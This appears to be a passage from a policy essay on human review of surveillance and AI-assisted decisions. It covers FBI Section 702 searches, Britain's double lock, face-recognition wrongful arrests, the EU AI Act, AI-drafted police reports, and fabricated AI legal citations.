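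An error rate also doesn't cover searches that staff never ran. Several witnesses worried that staff were avoiding legitimate searches and might miss a threat. Some employees feared "FISA jail", their name for the penalties for rule-breaking, although the FBI had found only six employees negligent in more than 800 cases by November 2024. The rise in searches in 2025 may mean that staff were becoming less nervous, but the increase alone can't show whether they were running the right searches.

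### What the reviewers could see

Since the reform, the Justice Department's National Security Division, which is outside the FBI, has reviewed every search that the FBI labelled as being about an American. It found seven searches about journalists that an FBI lawyer had approved without reminding the employee to ask the deputy director for approval. The form had correctly described them as media searches, so both the employee and the lawyer had the information they needed but missed this step.

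The division also samples searches labelled as being about foreigners. Among 11,165 of these, it found 66 (0.6%) that were really about Americans. One employee with outdated guidance was responsible for 37 of them. In most of these cases nobody had asked a lawyer, so no approver could have caught the mistakes. Reviewers found them only because they also checked searches that the approval rule didn't cover.

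But the division has no direct access to the FBI's search systems. It works from logs that the FBI supplies and asks for more information when it needs it. Unlogged searches are therefore very hard to find, and some filters in the software were producing them.

The FBI's "participants filter" let staff pick out people who had communicated with a surveillance target and open their messages. Mediafax's *Guvernul SUA ține secretă o hotărâre*, relaying a report by Wired, says the Justice Department told the court in February 2025 that the filter had been used for searches nobody had properly counted. The FBI switched it off the next month and later restored a modified version.

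On 17 March 2026 the court signed a ruling, still secret, on a wider problem. According to press reports summarised in IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*, the court found that filters gave analysts access to Americans' messages without the required approval, justification or record. It reportedly held that narrowing a set of results to one American's messages is itself a search, and ordered the agencies to rebuild the filters. The Justice Department is reportedly appealing. The government missed a 13 September deadline to publish the ruling or a summary, and two senators complained in October.

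Eight days after the ruling, the government published *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, a fact sheet that gives the FBI a compliance rate of 98.9%. The rate covers only searches that the FBI had identified as about Americans and the division had reviewed, so it leaves out any that the filters ran without a record. Nobody has published the number of filter searches. If, for example, the FBI logged 100 searches, 99 of which followed the rules, and filters ran another 20 without approval, the official rate would be 99% but the true rate would be 82.5% (99 ÷ 120).

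Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* accuses the government of covering up misuse. The missed deadline makes that accusation somewhat more credible, but judging how serious the misuse was would require reading the secret ruling. The episode supports later review by a second body, since the DOJ Office of the Inspector General reports that the division raised the filter problem with the court. The division would probably have found the problem sooner if it could have monitored the system directly.

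### What happened when the law expired

The 2024 reform extended Section 702 for only two years. In April 2026 the House rejected a five-year renewal and an 18-month one, and Congress extended the law to 30 April (Los Angeles Times, *Senate extends surveillance powers until April 30 after longer renewal collapsed*, 2026). After a further extension, the House rejected another by 218 votes to 198, partly because Democrats objected to the president's choice of acting intelligence director, and the law lapsed on 12 June.

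Collection continued because the court's ruling in March had also approved another year of surveillance, and the law lets an existing approval remain in force until it expires, as Shutt explains in *A US spying law expires amid distrust of Trump moves*. The current approval lasts until 17 March 2027. The rules on searching should last as long, because they are part of the procedures that the court approves each year.

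The duty to review searches is less secure. Under the 2024 law, the Justice Department's obligation to audit every search for an American's data was to end by 20 April 2026. FBI Director Kash Patel has since told Congress that the FBI has a "continuous double audit" of its searches, so the reviews may well be continuing. But if they depend on policy, officials can end them without a vote in Congress. In 2025, the FBI's audit office was already short of more than a dozen staff, and the FBI planned to merge it into another division.

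In April the House passed a bill that would renew Section 702 until 2029 and write into law the FBI's current practice of having its lawyers, not supervisors, approve these searches. ODNI would also review all the searches each month, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* The Senate refused to take up the bill. By late November Congress had not agreed on whether to add a renewal to the annual defence bill.

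More than 25 civil liberties groups want a court order before each search for an American's private messages. A judge would be much more independent than an FBI lawyer, and could refuse without worrying about colleagues' investigations. Court approval would take more time, however. At the 2025 rate, the FBI alone would bring about 30 requests every working day (7,413 ÷ 250), although it might bring fewer if each needed a judge. The government points out that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702. That strongly supports collecting foreigners' messages, but it is a weak argument against requiring a warrant to search for Americans' messages, because the figure doesn't show how much of the briefing came from such searches.

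### Britain's double lock

In Britain, a warrant to intercept someone's communications needs two approvals, an arrangement known as the double lock. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a secretary of state, usually the home or foreign secretary, decides whether the warrant is necessary and proportionate. A judicial commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge, must then approve that decision before the warrant takes effect. A commissioner who refuses must give written reasons, and the minister can ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who heads the commissioners, to reconsider. A warrant to intercept a member of Parliament normally needs the prime minister's approval as well.

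The two approvers can catch different faults. Suppose MI5, the domestic intelligence agency, wants to intercept a foreign diplomat's calls. The minister might refuse a lawful warrant because discovery would wreck a trade negotiation, but a judge couldn't properly refuse it on those grounds. The judge might refuse a warrant if the minister's reasons for wanting it are political. A second signature is more useful here than when two officers of the same rank check the same casualty estimate.

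The commissioner reviews the minister's conclusions using the same principles that a court applies when someone challenges a government decision. Critics feared that the commissioner would check only whether the minister had been irrational. In a 2018 notice, the commissioner's office promised closer scrutiny of necessity and proportionality.

In an urgent case the minister can issue the warrant alone, but a judicial commissioner must decide on it by the end of the third working day after the day of issue. A warrant issued on a Friday could run until the end of Wednesday. If the commissioner refuses, the warrant ends, and the commissioner can order the agency to destroy what it collected. The American attorney general has longer, but both systems set a fixed deadline, so an emergency approval can't continue indefinitely.

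Britain's "double lock", which requires approval from a minister and a judicial commissioner, can fail if both rely on the same assurance. In January 2023 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance, ruled that MI5 had broken the law for years in the way it stored and deleted intercepted data. Ministers, and later judicial commissioners, had approved warrants on the understanding that MI5 was handling the data properly. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner learned of the problem only when MI5 reported it in 2019. His inspectors could then examine MI5's systems, which nobody could have done by reading warrant applications.

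### What a refusal rate can show

British commissioners refuse few warrants, and the American court refuses few applications. These low refusal rates could mean that the judges approve anything, as critics often conclude, or that the applications are good, as governments conclude.

Suppose officials draft 1,000 applications, 50 of which they should never have written. In one agency, lawyers stop most of the bad ones before they reach a judge. In another, the lawyers stop none:

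| | Good lawyers, careful judge | Poor lawyers, careless judge |
|---|---|---|
| Bad applications stopped early | 45 | 0 |
| Applications the judge sees | 955 | 1,000 |
| Applications refused (all bad) | 4 | 4 |
| Refusal rate | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Bad applications approved | 1 | 46 |

The refusal rates are the same, but the second agency carries out 46 times as many unjustified wiretaps.

Counting only refusals also leaves out applications that a judge changed. The American courts' statistics for 2017 list 1,614 applications under FISA, of which the court refused 26 outright, or 1.6%. It also refused 50 in part and modified 391, so it refused or changed 29% in total. This is good evidence that the judges were reading the applications, but not that they caught the errors that mattered, since the court approved the last of the Carter Page applications that same year.

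The FBI keeps no record of requests that fail, so nobody can count how many its deputy director has refused. Abbate recalled refusing several sensitive searches, and another witness remembered "two or three". Judging an approver's work requires comparing a sample of approved requests with the underlying files, as the inspector general did with the Page applications.

### AI that proposes, ranks or drafts

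Software could be used when an agent chooses whom to search for, when the agent writes the justification, or when the results come back. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General describes one tool for the second stage, the FBI's "Query Assistant", a training tool that was due to launch in August 2025. An employee enters a proposed search and the reasons for it, and the tool rates the request as low, medium or high risk. The rating appears to reflect the risk that the search would break the rules, not how dangerous the American being searched for is.

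A tool like this could alert an employee to a missing fact. But the employee could also reword a weak request until its risk rating fell, and a lawyer who saw "low risk" at the top might read the request less carefully. Lawyers should decide on the request before they see the rating.

The law doesn't ensure that the approver knows about an AI's role. The 2024 reform requires the FBI to record the search term, the date, who ran the search and the facts that justified it, but none of these would show that software had suggested the term. Neither FISA's rules for wiretap applications nor the Investigatory Powers Act specifically requires applicants to disclose AI's role, although the officer who swears to an American application answers for its accuracy however he drafted it. The ethics principles that American intelligence agencies adopted for AI in 2020 call for human judgment, especially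 where an action could deprive someone of constitutional rights, but they don't specify who should exercise it. ODNI's headline figures don't separate searches that software suggested from those that an agent thought of, so outsiders can't tell how common software-suggested searches are.

The omission could matter a great deal. Suppose a foreign target has 400 American contacts, and a program ranks one of them, a chemistry teacher, as the most suspicious. The agent asks to search for her messages because she is "in contact with a target", which is true of all 400. A lawyer who didn't know about the ranking might assume that an experienced agent had picked her out, and so not ask why the program ranked her first or how often the people it ranks highest turn out to be innocent.

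AI could also increase the number of requests for approval. In a letter to Congress in November, the civil liberties groups warned that AI makes it "cheaper and easier than ever" to analyse Americans' data at scale, according to Banner and Backbone's *Will Congress Renew Warrantless Spying Before Democrats Take Over?* They were campaigning for a warrant requirement and gave no figures there. If FBI lawyers spent 20 minutes on each of the 7,413 searches in 2025, they needed about 2,470 hours. If AI suggestions multiplied the requests by ten and the FBI hired no more lawyers, each request would get two minutes.

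A program that drafts justifications creates a different risk, because it can produce a convincing argument from weak facts. The FBI's Woods procedures already require a supporting document for every factual claim in a wiretap application, but employees often failed to follow them. In 2021 the inspector general reported more than 400 breaches in 29 applications. AI could help by flagging claims that have no supporting document, provided that a person checks whether the documents for the other claims support them.

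The secret ruling on filters may matter most for AI that sorts results. An agent might run an approved search about a foreign target and use a program to list the most suspicious messages first. If 10 of the top 20 came from one American, the program would have done much the same as a filter that selects her messages, though nobody typed her name. Under the ruling's reported reasoning, that could count as a search for an American's data. Until the government publishes the ruling, outsiders can't tell whether an agent would need a lawyer's approval before using such a program.

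## Face-recognition matches and the decision to arrest

When a detective has only a picture of someone's face, such as one from a shop camera, face-recognition software can suggest a name. Police then have to decide how much to rely on that name. Several innocent people have gone to jail because officers treated the software's suggestion as an identification.

### Why the best match may be a stranger

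A detective uploads a still picture, called the probe image. The software turns the face into a string of numbers, compares it with the numbers for every photo in a database, such as one of mug shots or driving licence photos, and gives each pair a similarity score. It returns the highest-scoring photos in order, sometimes hundreds of them. A trained examiner then compares the faces by eye and may choose one as an "investigative lead".

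A high score means that two faces look alike to the software. It isn't the probability that they belong to the same person. Some photo always comes top, even if the database has no picture of the culprit, and then every match is wrong. Bigger databases also contain more lookalikes:

expected false matches = photos of other people × false-match rate.

The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) describes a police system in St. Louis with more than 250,000 mug shots. Suppose its software wrongly matches one stranger in 100,000. This rate is invented, because nobody has independently tested the software's accuracy on the poor images that police often use. At that rate, each search would produce an average of 2.5 false matches (250,000 ÷ 100,000). If the culprit is in the database half the time, and the software finds him in 90% of those cases, 100 searches would return 45 culprits and 250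 strangers, so only about 15% of the matches would be correct (45 ÷ 295).

After choosing a candidate, police may put his photo in a line-up, ask for a warrant and arrest him. Gary Wells, a psychologist at Iowa State University, told the Post that using a line-up to test the match can in effect trick the witness. The software has searched thousands of faces for those most like the culprit's, so a witness may well pick the candidate out of six photos even if he is innocent.

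### The arrest of Robert Williams

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for thirty hours. They believed he had stolen watches from a Shinola shop in 2018. Open Casebook's *Settlement Agreement in Williams v. City of Detroit* calls the case the first publicly reported wrongful arrest to result from a false face-recognition match.

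The software had compared a grainy image from the shop's camera with his driver's licence photo, according to the Detroit television station WXYZ. Jennifer Coulson, a trained image examiner for the state of Michigan, then picked him out of hundreds of possible matches. In a 2023 deposition quoted by the Post, she said she "loved" his facial hair growth pattern and the thickness of his lips and cheeks. She had clearly studied the face, so telling her to pay more attention might not have helped, because she was looking for similarities in photos that the software had selected for being similar.

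Detroit police next showed a photo line-up to a security contractor who had watched the shop's video but had never seen the thief in person. She chose Williams, but this added almost no evidence against him because she, like Coulson, was comparing his face with the video.

Detective Donald Bussa asked for a warrant. Michigan law requires a prosecutor to authorise a felony warrant in writing, and a magistrate judge issued this one. Williams sued, accusing Bussa of misleading the magistrate by leaving facts out of the application, according to *Williams v. City of Detroit*, a case page from the ACLU, the civil liberties group that represented him. The city settled without admitting liability, so no court ruled on the accusation.

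Each of these people left a different question unanswered. Coulson could judge only the photos, and the Michigan State Police say they rely on investigators to corroborate every lead. Bussa was best placed to find out whether Williams had been near the shop, but the police never connected Williams to the theft independently of the match. The prosecutor and the magistrate could have asked how Williams had become a suspect and what the witness had seen. The magistrate was independent of the police and had the authority to refuse, but depended on the detective for information, much as the judges who approved the Carter Page wiretaps depended on the FBI. The prosecutor's office later dismissed the case.

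### Detroit's rules since 2024

In June 2024 Detroit agreed to pay Williams $300,000 and change its procedures, as White (2024), in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*, reported. The terms are in the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024). They regulate every decision from the search to the arrest:

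| Decision | In the Williams case | Detroit's rule since 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Run a search | For a theft from a shop | Only for robbery, sexual assault, aggravated assault, homicide or first-degree home invasion |
| Choose a candidate | A state examiner picked Williams | Two examiners and a supervisor must sign |
| Hold a photo line-up | A contractor who had seen only the video picked him | The witness must have seen the culprit in person, and a supervisor must first confirm that reliable evidence besides the match points to the suspect |
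| Ask for a warrant or make an arrest | Police had the match and the line-up | Police need further independent evidence, and two commanders must approve in writing |

The first of these rules would have kept Detroit police from searching for a shoplifter's face at all. The last rule doesn't allow an arrest based only on a match and a line-up, even when both identify the same person. The officer running the line-up must not know which photo shows the suspect and must show the photos one at a time. Nobody may tell the witness that software suggested anyone.

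The settlement also gives prosecutors and judges more information about the match. Officers must attach a report on it to any warrant request. The report must show the probe image before and after editing, describe flaws such as poor light, give the date of the matching photo, and state how many other photos of the person the database holds. If the database holds four photos of the person and the software matched only one, a judge or defence lawyer can ask why it missed the other three. The form has boxes for "approved" and "denied", so it can record refusals too.

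Five police signatures are a lot, but all five people work for the same department. The commanders' approval is the most useful check because they see the evidence gathered after the match, while the two examiners and their supervisor mainly see faces. The rule doesn't define "independent", and it lists eyewitness testimony as an example of suitable evidence, so a vague description that fits thousands of men could qualify. The paragraph on commanders' approval also makes no provision for emergencies. An officer who finds a murder suspect about to board a bus would still need two written approvals before arresting him based on the investigation.

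Detroit had already tightened its rules in 2023, after police arrested a woman for carjacking when she was eight months pregnant. James White, the police chief at the time, said there must be other evidence that a suspect had the "means, ability and opportunity" to commit the crime, according to ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*. The settlement makes such promises harder to abandon because the court can enforce it until June 2028, and the police may not propose weaker protections before then. The department also had to audit its face-recognition arrests from 2017 to 2023 and notify prosecutors of any that lacked independent evidence.

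### Arrests without other evidence

Detroit's rules don't apply to other police departments. The Washington Post identified 75 American police departments that used face recognition, and 40 of them shared records of cases in which it had led to arrests. Records from 17 departments lacked enough detail to show whether officers had looked for other evidence. Among the other 23, 15 departments in 12 states had arrested people identified through the software without any independent evidence linking them to the crime. In most cases this broke the department's own policy.

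The survey counts departments, so it doesn't show that two-thirds of face-recognition arrests lacked other evidence. A department with one such arrest counts the same as a department with fifty. The sample also leaves out departments that keep poor records or refused to share them, and their practices may well be worse. Still, the survey shows that a written warning against relying on a match often fails when nobody has to review the evidence and approve the arrest.

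The Post found eight people whom police had wrongfully arrested after a match, seven of them Black. In federal tests in 2019, some programs misidentified Black and Asian people up to 100 times as often as they misidentified white men, though the best programs may have improved since then.

Christopher Gatlin's case had almost every fault that Detroit's rules try to prevent. Police near St. Louis were looking for a man who had beaten a security guard, and they ran face recognition on a blurry image in which a hood and surgical mask hid part of his face. The software listed several people, and a detective pursued Gatlin. The guard had a brain injury and remembered little. When shown a photo line-up, he first put Gatlin's photo on the discard pile and pointed to another man, but an officer kept prompting him until he chose Gatlin. The complaint said only that Gatlin "has been identified". He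 spent 16 months in jail before a judge watched the recording of the line-up and threw out the identification.

Police have a reasonable case for using face recognition. It gave investigators useful leads after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, and they then collected phone locations and social media posts. Louis Kelly, a prosecutor in Kentucky, defended local officers who had arrested people without such evidence, saying officers must be able to use common sense. But common sense is a weak safeguard, because people are poor at telling similar-looking strangers apart. Fortune (2025) blamed the institutions that misuse the software more than the companies that make it.

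Police have continued to make the same mistakes. In April 2025 New York police arrested Trevis Williams after a face-recognition match and a line-up, although the victim had described a man about eight inches shorter. The Daily Record (2026) reported on a woman jailed in Maryland after a faulty face-recognition tip. Mitha Nandagopalan, a lawyer at the Innocence Project, told the paper that officers who ask for a warrant without mentioning face recognition are "hiding or burying the unreliable step".

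The Washington Post's *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (2024) found that hundreds of people had been arrested after a match and that many never learned of the match. At the time of the survey, only seven states had laws explicitly requiring disclosure. A judge who doesn't know about the match can't ask for the evidence that should support it.

### When a European judge must approve

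European Union law regulates the face-recognition search itself, with different rules for live and recorded images. Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) explains that live systems capture and compare faces in real time, while others search recordings afterwards.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned police from using live identification in public places, with three exceptions. According to *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, a copy of the text from the law firm Mishcon de Reya, police may use it to search for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to search for suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. Police can use an exception only if their country has passed a law allowing it.

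Each use needs prior approval from a judge or an independent administrative authority whose decision is binding. The approver must be satisfied that the use is necessary, proportionate, and limited to the time, place and people strictly required. In urgent cases, police may start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. If the approver refuses, police must stop immediately and delete all the data and results. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* adds that the emergency route applies only when police could not possibly have obtained approval first.

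The police must make their request within 24 hours, but the article sets no deadline for the answer. Britain's rule on urgent interception warrants does set one. Deleting a match is also an incomplete remedy if officers have already acted on it. Suppose cameras at a station identify a man at noon, police arrest him at 12.05, and a judge refuses the request the next morning. Deleting the match doesn't undo his night in a cell, and it might remove the evidence he needs to show why the police picked him.

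The judge approves the use of the cameras, not the arrest of anyone the software flags. If 50,000 people walk through the station and the software wrongly matches one in 10,000 to the wanted man, officers will receive five false alerts under a valid approval. To address this, the Act separately prohibits basing any decision with an adverse legal effect, such as an arrest, solely on the system's output.

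Williams's case began with a recording. The European Commission's *Article 26*, an official copy of the relevant rules, gives police up to 48 hours to request approval for a targeted search of recorded images, again with deletion if the request fails. But they need no approval for the "initial identification of a potential suspect" based on objective facts directly linked to the crime. Identifying an unknown thief from a shop's video would probably fall under this exception. So the EU requires a judge's approval when police already have a suspect, but usually not for the kind of search that led to Williams. The ban on decisions based solely on the system's output still applies.

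### The two-person check in Article 14(5)

The Act also forbids anyone to take an "action or decision" based on a remote biometric identification unless at least two people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The current text is in the European Commission's *Article 14*. The rule applies to systems that find out who somebody is from a distance, but not to those that only check whether people are who they claim to be.

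The phrase "action or decision" is broad enough to include putting someone in a line-up or following him home, so police couldn't wait until the arrest to make the check. The clause also requires the approvers to have the necessary competence and authority. The rest of Article 14 requires the system to be designed to help them interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias and override the result.

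The wording is weaker on information, time and independence. Two people must compare the faces, but they don't have to see any other information or spend a minimum time. "Separately" suggests that each should reach a conclusion alone. However, the Act's explanatory note on this rule, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, allows both people to come from one organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. Under the note, automatic log entries may also be enough to record their checks. An officer could therefore comply by running a search, clicking "confirm" and asking the colleague at the next desk to do the same.

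The clause exempts police, migration, border and asylum work from the two-person check where EU or national law treats the check as disproportionate. A parliament can therefore exempt every police force in the country, though a force can't exempt itself because it is short of staff. The exception covers authorities whose mistakes can lead to someone losing their liberty or being denied asylum. If a country used it fully, a stadium would need two people to confirm a match before its guards turned a fan away, while the police outside could act after one officer had checked it. The police still couldn't arrest someone solely on the software's output, but it is unclear how much more they would need. The Future of Privacy Forum connects that ban to the two-person check. This doesn't clarify what police would need where national law has removed the check.

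None of this binds anyone yet. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act (the regulation is on EUR-Lex, its legal database) and postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as this one from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

### Two people looking at one picture

Two examiners are independent only if they tend to make different mistakes. If both compare the same blurred still with the same lookalike, a resemblance that fools one will probably fool the other. A second examiner is more useful when the first was careless or missed a visible difference such as a scar. Hiding the first examiner's answer from the second also helps, but it doesn't make up for detail missing from the picture.

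In the St. Louis example, 100 names from the software's lists include 15 culprits and 85 strangers. Suppose an examiner confirms 90% of the culprits and wrongly confirms half of the strangers, while phone records place 90% of the culprits but only 1% of the strangers near the crime. These rates are invented, and only experiments can show how much a second reviewer catches.

| Check | Culprits left | Strangers left | Share who are culprits |
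|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 85 | 15% |
| One examiner | 13.5 | 42.5 | 24% |
| Two examiners who make the same mistakes | 13.5 | 42.5 | 24% |
| Two examiners whose mistakes are unrelated | 12.2 | 21.3 | 36% |
| Phone records, with no examiner | 13.5 | 0.9 | 94% |

Even with two completely independent examiners, the list still contains more strangers than culprits. The phone records are much better at separating the two, because looking like the culprit doesn't make a person's phone more likely to have been at the scene.

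A useful test of separate evidence is whether it would have turned out differently if the software had picked the wrong person. Phone records, fingerprints and DNA usually pass this test. In New Jersey, police arrested Nijeer Parks, whom the software had matched, even though DNA and fingerprints from the scene of the robbery pointed to someone else. A line-up built around the match often fails the test, because the witness might have chosen any close lookalike.

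Separate evidence can also catch mistakes that have nothing to do with faces. Miami police jailed Jason Vernau for three days in 2024 over a fraudulent $36,000 cheque. The software had correctly identified him as the man in the bank's video clip, and examiners checking the match would have agreed. But the bank had sent police a clip of the wrong customer, and Vernau had been cashing a legitimate cheque for $1,500. According to his lawyer, the police never checked his accounts or the time of the transaction, either of which would have revealed the mistake.

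If police need such evidence, they will have to leave some correct matches unused, because some culprits leave their phones at home and no fingerprints behind. That is acceptable before an arrest, when the alternative may be months in jail for an innocent person. Requiring the evidence would be excessive before a detective merely looks up where a candidate works. For a step like that, a check by a second person is a sensible precaution that takes little effort. Article 14(5) requires the same two-person check for both steps.

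## Evidence, police reports and court filings written with AI

A detective who wants a warrant has to put the evidence in writing, and AI can now draft much of that document. Lawyers also use AI to write arguments, and some judges' staff have used it to write rulings. Someone approves the finished document by signing it, but signing takes a second and doesn't show whether the signer checked anything.

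### What a signature promises

American courts rely on four kinds of signed or sworn statement, with different penalties if they turn out to be false:

| Statement | What the signer vouches for | What makes a false one punishable | Who may suffer the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer's report | It matches what the officer saw and did | Usually a deliberate falsehood | The officer, through discipline or prosecution |
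| Sworn application for a warrant | The facts offered as grounds are true | A lie, or reckless disregard for the truth | The officer, and the prosecution if the court excludes the evidence |
| Lawyer's filing | The law and facts have support, after a reasonable inquiry | Carelessness can be enough | The lawyer, usually the firm, sometimes the client |
| Witness's or expert's evidence | The witness believes it, and an expert's methods are reliable | A deliberate falsehood | The witness, for perjury, and the party that loses the evidence |

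These standards matter because AI often produces false statements that the signer honestly believes. Suppose a draft report includes a false admission by a suspect that a bag of drugs is his, and the officer signs it believing it is accurate. She probably hasn't committed a crime, because she didn't lie. If she repeats the admission in a warrant application, the suspect can challenge the warrant under the Supreme Court's decision in *Franks v. Delaware* (1978). He must show that she lied or was reckless, and that the application would have failed without the false statement. A court might find her reckless if she signed the draft without reading it, but probably not if she read it and trusted it too much.

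A lawyer has less excuse for not checking, because under Rule 11 of the federal civil rules, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, its legal arguments have a basis in law and its factual claims have evidence behind them or are likely to. Signing without that inquiry breaks the rule, even if the lawyer believes everything in the filing.

### From body camera to police report

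Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, sells Draft One, a program that writes police reports. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes how it works. When an officer stops recording, the camera uploads the audio and software transcribes it. Five minutes later, the officer can select the recording, enter the type of incident and the seriousness of any charge, and choose a length of up to about 800 words. The officer can also dictate or type extra details. The program then writes a narrative, usually in the first person, and puts "[INSERT]" where it lacks information.

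According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, Draft One uses a version of ChatGPT and works only from audio. If a man silently raises his hands, the draft will leave that out unless the officer adds it. EFF also asks how the software interprets someone who says "yeah" throughout a conversation just to show he is listening. A draft might record that as agreement, or even a confession.

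Before copying or submitting the text, the officer types their name under a statement. In the standard version, the officer declares that they have reviewed the report in detail, believe it matches their recollection, and will testify to its accuracy if needed. Departments can change the wording.

They can also turn on two features meant to make officers read the draft. The first inserts absurd sentences, such as one about a spy network of "highly trained squirrels", and blocks the report until the officer deletes them. An officer can find these sentences by skimming the text, without comparing it with the recording. The second requires the officer to change a minimum share of the words, set between 10% and 40%. Moving or deleting words counts, so an officer could meet the lowest requirement by cutting 30 words from a 300-word draft and leave every mistake in place.

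By default, Draft One doesn't work for felonies or incidents that led to an arrest, though a department can lift either restriction. Less helpfully, when a department creates a new type of user account, its holders can by default draft from transcripts but can't watch the video until an administrator allows it. They could therefore sign a report without being able to check it against the best evidence.

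### The missing first drafts

In July 2025 EFF reported that Draft One kept no copy of the AI's draft after an officer pasted the text into the department's records system and closed the window. If a report contained a falsehood, only the officer could say whether they or the AI had introduced it. The log recorded that an officer had requested a draft and signed the statement, but not what the officer had changed.

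An Axon product manager had told police that this was "by design", because the company didn't want to create "more disclosure headaches" for departments and prosecutors. In a statement to Ars Technica for *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*, Axon replied that officers remain fully responsible for their reports and that a person must edit, review and approve each one. It added that Draft One follows ordinary police practice, in which departments save only the final report.

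Axon is right about ordinary practice, but the comparison is weak. An officer who types and deletes a sentence is a witness revising their own account, whereas Draft One's first version comes from software that didn't witness the event. The officer may adopt that version without remembering the event that way.

EFF also found that some departments couldn't tell which reports the software had helped to write. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, had no way to list them. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, requires a disclosure in each report, so it could search for that wording, and it found more than 3,000 reports from about four months. Axon's current guide describes a report that lists a department's overall use of Draft One, so this problem should now be smaller.

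The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, has refused to accept police narratives written with AI. In a memo, the office said it hopes such reports will become reliable but cited "legitimate concerns" about products on the market. Its refusal is a stronger check than another police signature because prosecutors don't work for the police and can reject a report, but the check depends on officers admitting that they used AI.

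### California's and Utah's laws

California's SB 524, in force since January 2026, requires a police report written with AI to name the program and carry the sentence "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence", according to *SB 524 — Creates Recordkeeping Requirements for AI-Assisted Police Reports* (2025), a summary by the law firm LCW. The officer must sign to verify that they have reviewed the report and that its facts are true and correct. PolicyRisk, which summarises legislation, adds that the department must keep the first AI draft for as long as the final report. It must also keep an audit trail showing who used the AI and which recordings went into the report.

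Only the signed report counts as the officer's statement, so an officer does not have to answer for an error in the AI draft that she corrected. A defence lawyer could still use the draft to ask her why she left another error in.

EFF had pointed out that Draft One couldn't comply with the bill because it kept no drafts. Axon has since added an option to keep them, which it says in its guide "supports new legislation". The law therefore led Axon to change the product, which criticism alone had not done. But the option is off by default, so departments in states without such a law may never use it.

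The option also leaves gaps, because it keeps the AI's original version but none of the officer's later edits, and Axon doesn't store the details that officers dictate or type beforehand. If a saved draft includes a knife that nobody mentions on the recording, the officer may have added it from memory or the AI may have invented it, and a reviewer can't tell which from the draft alone. A department can also choose to delete drafts along with the recordings they were based on, though Axon warns against this where the department must keep its reports for longer.

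Utah's S.B. 180, passed in 2025, requires a disclaimer on police reports written wholly or partly with generative AI, and the author must certify that they have read and checked the report. The law does not require anyone to keep the AI draft, so an investigator may know that AI helped to write a report but not which words came from it.

### Invented cases

*Mata v. Avianca*, decided by a federal judge in New York in June 2023, made the problem of false filings widely known. Roberto Mata was suing the airline over an injury from a serving cart. One of his lawyers, Steven Schwartz, did his research with ChatGPT, which produced six fake court decisions. He asked it whether one of them was real and accepted its answer that it was. Schwartz couldn't practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief without reading any of the cases. The judge fined the two lawyers and their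 firm $5,000, partly because the lawyers stood by the cases after the airline's lawyers couldn't find them.

In June 2025 the English High Court ruled on two such matters together in *Ayinde*. In one, a junior barrister had cited five cases that didn't exist. In the other, 18 of 45 cited cases didn't exist, and the solicitor had relied on his own client's research. The court held that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources, even when someone else did the research. It also told heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical measures to prevent false citations, and warned that future hearings would examine whether they had. Lawyers who break these duties can face anything from a public reprimand to proceedings for contempt of court.

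False citations have continued to appear in court filings. By the end of 2025, a public database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 700 cases worldwide, many involving people without a lawyer. The total is certainly higher now, and it includes only the false citations that somebody noticed.

Penalties have varied widely in recent American cases. Greenberg Traurig's *When Using AI Isn't An Excuse* (2026) describes *Mercante v. Tarzia*, in which a lawyer admitted that he hadn't checked the cases an AI tool gave him. In October 2026 the judge found that he had violated Rule 11 but only warned him. In another case, a Delaware judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them, according to Keckley's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* (2026). The third had received the brief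 at the last minute. Sparing him was fair, but it also rewards lawyers for signing a last-minute brief instead of refusing to.

The harshest result came in *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a New York trademark case. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) reports that 14 of the 60 cases cited in one of the defence lawyer's briefs didn't exist. He had run the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. He then filed two more documents with false citations while the court was investigating the brief. The judge entered judgment against his client in February 2026 and in October ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 in fees. Rule 11 bars a judge from fining a client for a lawyer's baseless legal argument, but it didn't prevent this client from losing the case.

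The judge in *Flycatcher* also held that a court must find bad faith before imposing a sanction on its own initiative. So a careless lawyer may escape punishment if the judge discovers the false citations and the other side doesn't ask for a penalty.

### When the court itself signs

In July 2025 two federal judges withdrew rulings that their staff had drafted with AI. Judge Julien Neals's ruling in a New Jersey shareholder lawsuit contained quotations that weren't in the cases it cited. An intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission. In Mississippi, Judge Henry Wingate's order blocking a state law on diversity programmes named parties unrelated to the case. A law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft it. In October both judges told Senator Chuck Grassley that the drafts had been issued before the usual review.

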